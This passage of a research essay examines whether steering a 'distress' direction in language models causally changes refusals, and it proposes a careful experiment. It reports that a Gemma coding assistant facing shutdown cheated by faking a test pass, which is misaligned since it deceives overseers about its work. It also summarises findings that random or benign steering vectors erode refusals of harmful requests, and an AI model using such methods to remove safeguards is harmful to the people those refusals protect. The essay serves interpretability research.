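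### Steering disturbs refusal on its own

Strong steering can weaken refusals even when the direction is random. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models in 1,000 random directions and gave them 100 harmful requests, none of which the unaltered models fulfilled. With steering, Llama 3.1 8B fulfilled 4.6% of the requests on average and Qwen2.5 7B fulfilled 3.8%. Llama's rate was 13% for requests about fraud and deception and 0.1% for sexual content.

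The researchers also steered Llama along 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder. Of these, 817 made it fulfil at least one harmful request, and the most effective ones had innocuous labels such as "brand identity".

These changes were large. In Llama, each random vector was three-quarters as long as the average activation. A random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given activation, so adding one this long turns the activation by about 37 degrees. Llama's accuracy on general knowledge questions still fell by less than one percentage point, so a model can keep its abilities while losing some of its refusals.

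Korznikov and colleagues found that the harmful features had a cosine similarity close to zero with a refusal direction, so the features did not simply point away from refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found a much stronger connection to refusal for vectors that represent traits such as sycophancy and openness. They tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In all but the smallest, the more a vector pointed toward refusal, the more it reduced harmful compliance, with correlations of −0.92 to −0.95. The reported p-value implies that each correlation rests on only about nine vectors.

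Li and colleagues then steered with each vector after removing the part that lay along the refusal direction. This shrank the effect by an average of 15 to 25% in the five larger models and 11% in the smallest. The overlap with the refusal direction therefore accounts for only a small part of the effect, even though it predicts the effect very well.

The researchers suggest that refusal has more than one dimension, or that later layers turn the remaining disturbance back into a shift along the refusal direction. The second explanation may also apply to Sun and colleagues' emotion axes.

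The size of these effects depends on the request. For plain harmful requests, steering changed the compliance rate by an average of 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. When the requests also contained simple attack text, the average change reached 20.6 points in one model.

Developers can cause the same problem while trying to make a model more useful. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3 8B toward compliance using a vector derived entirely from harmless instructions. The model's harmful compliance rate on HarmBench rose from 2% to 38.5%. This is not very surprising, because the researchers built the vector by contrasting refusals with compliant replies, which makes it close to a reversed refusal direction.

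Their other vector is more informative, since it only encouraged the model to write in JSON, a data format. In Llama 2 7B, it raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 61% to 74%, but also raised compliance with harmful requests from zero to 11.5%. Xiong and colleagues found that both vectors changed the model's predictions most in the first few words of the reply. They also report that the two vectors moved similar shares of harmful requests (60.8% and 58.2%) into the region of harmless ones on a two-dimensional map of the activations. The compliance vector still raised harmful compliance more, so the map does little to explain the difference between them.

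Most of these experiments began with models that almost never fulfilled harmful requests, so they could detect a drop in refusals but hardly a rise. The shed owner's problem is a needless refusal, which steering can also cause. Li and colleagues found that a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which pointed toward refusal, sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. Random directions can also affect how often a model refuses harmless requests. When Miao and colleagues steered Qwen3 8B on calm, harmless requests, adding either a random direction or the refusal direction raised the refusal rate from 6.25% to 8.85%, and subtracting either one raised it to 8.33%.

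Researchers therefore need to compare an emotion vector with many random vectors of the same length. The probability that it would have a larger effect than all 99 random vectors by chance is 1 in 100. But this test may be too easy to pass, given the effect a vector for JSON can have. A stricter test would add vectors for real but irrelevant contrasts, such as formal and informal writing, or rain and sunshine.

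### Activations that no message produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost certainly no prompt exactly reproduces the activations of a steered model. Prompts consist of separate tokens, so one could number all possible prompts 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each prompt produces one point in a continuous space, and moving a point by some vector will almost never land it exactly on another prompt's point. The researchers conclude that steering a model into giving harmful answers doesn't show that a user could get them by typing.

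The proof concerns exact matches, so it also applies to a change too small to alter any word of the reply. Whether we can learn anything about real messages from steering depends on how far it moves the activations and whether later layers respond to the difference.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention move activations outside their natural range. They use a simple example to show why even copying real values can do this. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre.

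The same could happen with the shed owner's message. A distress value of 2 occurs naturally in the distressed version, but perhaps only alongside other changes that the calm version lacks.

Leaving the natural range is sometimes harmless. If a later layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the layer's output stays the same. But an unnatural activation can also trigger computations that normally stay inactive. The model might then refuse for a reason that never applies to real users, and the result would look just like confirmation of the hypothesis.

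One remedy is to keep the change as small as the one distress itself causes, as Miao and colleagues did in their test at natural strength. Researchers could also check whether the altered activation is about as close to real activations as real activations are to one another.

Even the path steering takes between two natural states may matter. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested this with questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. Steering along a curve fitted to the model's natural activations gave more natural outputs than steering in a straight line. The model's representation of distress may also follow a curve as the distress grows from mild worry to panic.

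Testing several steering strengths helps because an effect that appears only at an extreme setting is weak evidence about ordinary messages. But a smooth increase with strength doesn't show that the direction represents the intended emotion. Under random steering at the strongest setting Korznikov and colleagues tried, Llama complied with one harmful request 18% of the time. In Falcon3 7B, compliance peaked at 3% and then fell because stronger steering produced nonsense, which the researchers counted as safe. Researchers should therefore compare an emotion direction with random and irrelevant directions at every strength tested.

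### What else a direction carries

A direction that separates distressed from calm messages may also reflect their topic, the tone of reply they call for, or how vulnerable the user seems. For example, a user might write, "I'm eleven, my parents are away and I'm having a nice day. How do I cut the padlock off the shed?" This user is calm but vulnerable. If the message scores high on the supposed distress direction, that direction probably represents vulnerability.

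Directions for different emotions can easily end up similar, as they did in a small experiment with Google's Gemma 2 2B. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, which reports the experiment, was published independently, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-assisted writing. When the author computed directions for "calm" and "confident" from 100 pairs of handpicked stories, their cosine similarity was only 0.11. With 500 pairs written by a language model, it rose to 0.88. The author interprets this to mean that both directions had come to represent little more than pleasantness.

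Making two directions perpendicular doesn't solve this. The author also computed a direction for whether an AI agent had authorization to act, and removed its overlap with the "calm" direction. Steering along the result still moved the replies' activations toward "calm" almost half as much as it moved them along the intended direction. The steering changed what the model wrote, and the new text had its own emotional tone.

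### Reading a signal without controlling it

In the experiment's main task, Gemma played a coding assistant that had failed a test seven times and faced shutdown if it failed again. It could keep trying honestly or cheat by faking a pass. Without steering, it cheated 26% of the time. Steering toward "calm" and "confident" together raised this to 44%, and steering the other way lowered it to 4%.

Adding and subtracting an emotion seem to have opposite effects on cheating in this task, but they didn't in a second task with a different way to cheat. Without steering, Gemma cheated 46% of the time on the second task, and every emotional setting lowered that rate, whether the author added or subtracted the emotion. When adding and subtracting a direction change behaviour in the same way, the steering may simply be disrupting the model. Similarly, removing a single sparse autoencoder feature and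 adding it both increased cheating by about 25 percentage points.

The author then tested whether a probe could predict cheating from Gemma's activations before the reply. Given one case of cheating and one honest case, the probe scored the cheating case higher 80 to 90% of the time if its training data included other examples from the same conditions. On conditions left out of training, it did no better than chance. It had mostly learned to recognize conditions in which Gemma often cheated. A distress probe could fail in the same way by learning to recognize particular openings.

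Other directions, which the author trained on activations from the replies, did detect cheating as it happened. But subtracting one of them while Gemma wrote had no consistent effect. Across three conditions, the average change in cheating was zero according to one AI judge and a drop of 9 points according to another. Almost all of that drop came from one condition.

The experiment had only 30 to 50 replies per condition, so it could have missed a 20-point effect in any one of them. The author also subtracted the directions at a different layer from the one used for emotion steering, so the choice of layer could account for some of the difference between the two methods' results. Still, the experiment is a good example of why a probe that detects distress accurately might not give researchers a dependable way to change refusals.

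### Changed answers and miscounted ones

Even if an experiment shows that a representation of distress increases refusals, some of those refusals could be right, since despair matters more to a question about medication doses than to one about a padlock. Experts could sort the requests by whether distress should affect the reply, before seeing any replies. They would also need to judge the quality of the replies, because fewer refusals can come with riskier answers, as in Goel and colleagues' test of labels.

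Automatic judges can introduce a more basic error by miscounting replies that comfort the user without answering. Suppose that 10% of calm users get a plain refusal, while 10% of distressed users get a plain refusal and another 10% get only comfort. If a judge recognizes 95% of the plain refusals but only 40% of the comforting non-answers, it will report:

- calm: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5%
- distressed: 0.95 × 10 + 0.40 × 10 = 13.5%

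The real increase of 10 percentage points now looks like 4. An intervention that turned every plain refusal into comfort would also seem to reduce refusals of distressed users from 13.5% to 8%, even though none of the refused users had received an answer.

A judge might also make the opposite error and count a refusal as an answer because it offers a safer alternative. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li and colleagues found that models soften refusals mainly by offering such alternatives.

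The Gemma experiment shows how much the choice of judge can matter. In one condition, the first judge counted cheating in 80% of the replies, while the second counted it in 33% of the same replies. Across a wider sample, their agreement on cheating was 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Cheating is arguably easier to define than a helpful response to a frightened person.

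### Sufficient, necessary or both

A representation of distress is sufficient for extra refusals if setting it to its distressed value while the model processes a calm message produces them. It is necessary if setting it to its calm value while the model processes a distressed message removes them. A representation can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

In two hypothetical models, C and D, a distressed opening both strengthens the model's representation of the user's distress and triggers a learned association with words like "shaking". Model C refuses if either effect is present, while Model D refuses only if both are.

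| Model | Calm message | Calm message with distressed value | Distressed message with calm value | Distressed message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Answers | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| D | Answers | Answers | Answers | Refuses |

In model C, the representation is sufficient for refusal but not necessary, since the word association causes a refusal without it. In model D, it is necessary but not sufficient. The mediated share for model C is therefore 100% with the calm wording and zero with the distressed wording, and these values are reversed for model D. A researcher who ran only one of the two tests would conclude that the distress representation explains either all of the effect or none of it.

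The two estimates for Phi-4-mini in Goel and colleagues' test of guidance also differed, though less sharply.

A model could keep refusing after researchers remove its representation of distress, even if that representation caused the original refusals. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that some parts of a model are normally inactive on a task but take over when a researcher disables another part.

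### When both tests mislead

The main finding of Makelov and colleagues is more troubling because an intervention along a direction can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce it. A direction may combine two components. The first varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output. The second normally stays constant but would affect the output if it changed. Swapping values along the combined direction changes the second component by an amount that depends on the first, and this changes the output.

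Suppose a model's activations consist of three numbers. The first represents the user's distress, but later layers don't use it. The second is always zero for real messages. The third depends on its association with words like "shaking". The model refuses if the second and third add up to more than 0.5.

The calm shed message produces (0, 0, 0) and the distressed one (2, 0, 1), so the model refuses the distressed user because of the word association alone. Now suppose a researcher believes that the distress direction is d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The values along d are 0 for the calm message and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for the distressed one. Swapping them gives:

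- calm message: (0, 0, 0) + 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.72, 0.96, 0)
- distressed message: (2, 0, 1) − 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.28, −0.96, 1)

The second and third numbers now add up to 0.96 for the calm message, which the model refuses, and 0.04 for the distressed message, which it answers. Both tests seem to prove that the representation of distress causes the refusal, although the model doesn't use that representation. Running the swap in both directions therefore isn't enough to prove causation.

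Makelov and colleagues found a real case of this in a task where a model had to complete a sentence with the right name. They searched for the direction that best changed the model's answer when swapped, and they found one in a layer that contributes very little to the task. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to this problem, and they found a direction there that passed further checks.

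The result also depends on how researchers choose the direction. If they search for whatever changes refusals, they will find a direction that uses the second number in the example. Taking the difference between average activations for calm and distressed messages avoids this, because the second number is the same for both. That difference is (2, 0, 1), which leaves out the false pathway but includes the word association. If the calm and distressed texts used the same emotional words, the third number would cancel out too, leaving (2, 0, 0). Swapping along that direction would not change refusals, which is the correct result for this model.

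### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would learn a direction for distress without using refusals at all, then swap its value between calm and distressed versions of the same request. The texts for learning the direction would contain no requests, and emotional vocabulary would be equally common in both groups:

| | Emotional words | No emotional words |
|---|---|---|
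| Distressed user | "I am shaking and I can't calm down." | "The bailiffs come at nine and I haven't slept since Sunday." |
| Calm user | "I teach first aid, and today we covered shaking and how to calm people down." | "The bailiffs never came, and I slept until nine." |

Subtracting the average activation for the bottom row from the average for the top row would cancel much of the effect of vocabulary. The full set would need to balance topics in the same way. Before using the direction, the researchers would test it on new topics and opening styles. Messages from calm but vulnerable users, and from users describing someone else's distress, should score low on it.

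They would then run each request with both openings. The openings may differ in length, but the request itself has the same tokens in both versions, so its activations can be matched one by one. For a token with activation h in the calm version and k in the distressed version, the swap is:

- calm message: h′ = h + (k·d − h·d)d
- distressed message: k′ = k + (h·d − k·d)d

The swap gives each request its own natural change instead of an average one. Researchers would have to repeat it at each later layer, because attention can copy information about the user's distress from the opening back into the request.

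Researchers would make changes of the same size as the distress swap along several hundred random directions and a range of irrelevant ones, including directions for joy and for distress words that don't describe the user. They would also measure how the swap changes the values along the harmfulness and refusal directions, which could show how distress affects refusals. If the distress direction overlaps with the refusal direction, they could run the swap with and without the shared part.

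The requests should include harmless ones, harmful ones, and some that experts think should be answered differently when the user is distressed. Some of the harmful requests should be borderline, so that any added caution can be detected. Raters who don't know which intervention produced each reply would sort the replies into answers, partial answers, comfort without an answer, and refusals.

The experiment would have to be larger than existing ones, such as that of Miao and colleagues, which tested 128 requests. Suppose the swap makes the model refuse 7% of harmless requests that it would otherwise answer, and answer 2% that it would otherwise refuse. The experiment would need about 280 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting this net change of 5 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. If the figures were 4% and 2%, it would need about 1,200.

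If the distress direction had a clearly larger effect than the controls, the results for harmless requests could be read as follows:

| Distressed value in calm message | Calm value in distressed message | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| More refusals | Fewer refusals | The representation carries at least part of the effect |
| More refusals | No change | It can cause refusals, but the distressed wording also has another route |
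| No change | Fewer refusals | It contributes only together with something else in the wording |
| No change | No change | This direction does not carry a detectable part of the effect |

The last result wouldn't rule out distress altogether, because one direction may capture only part of it, as Du and colleagues found for sentiment. The researchers could repeat the swap with several distress directions at once, though each added direction would make it harder to exclude tone, topic and vulnerability.
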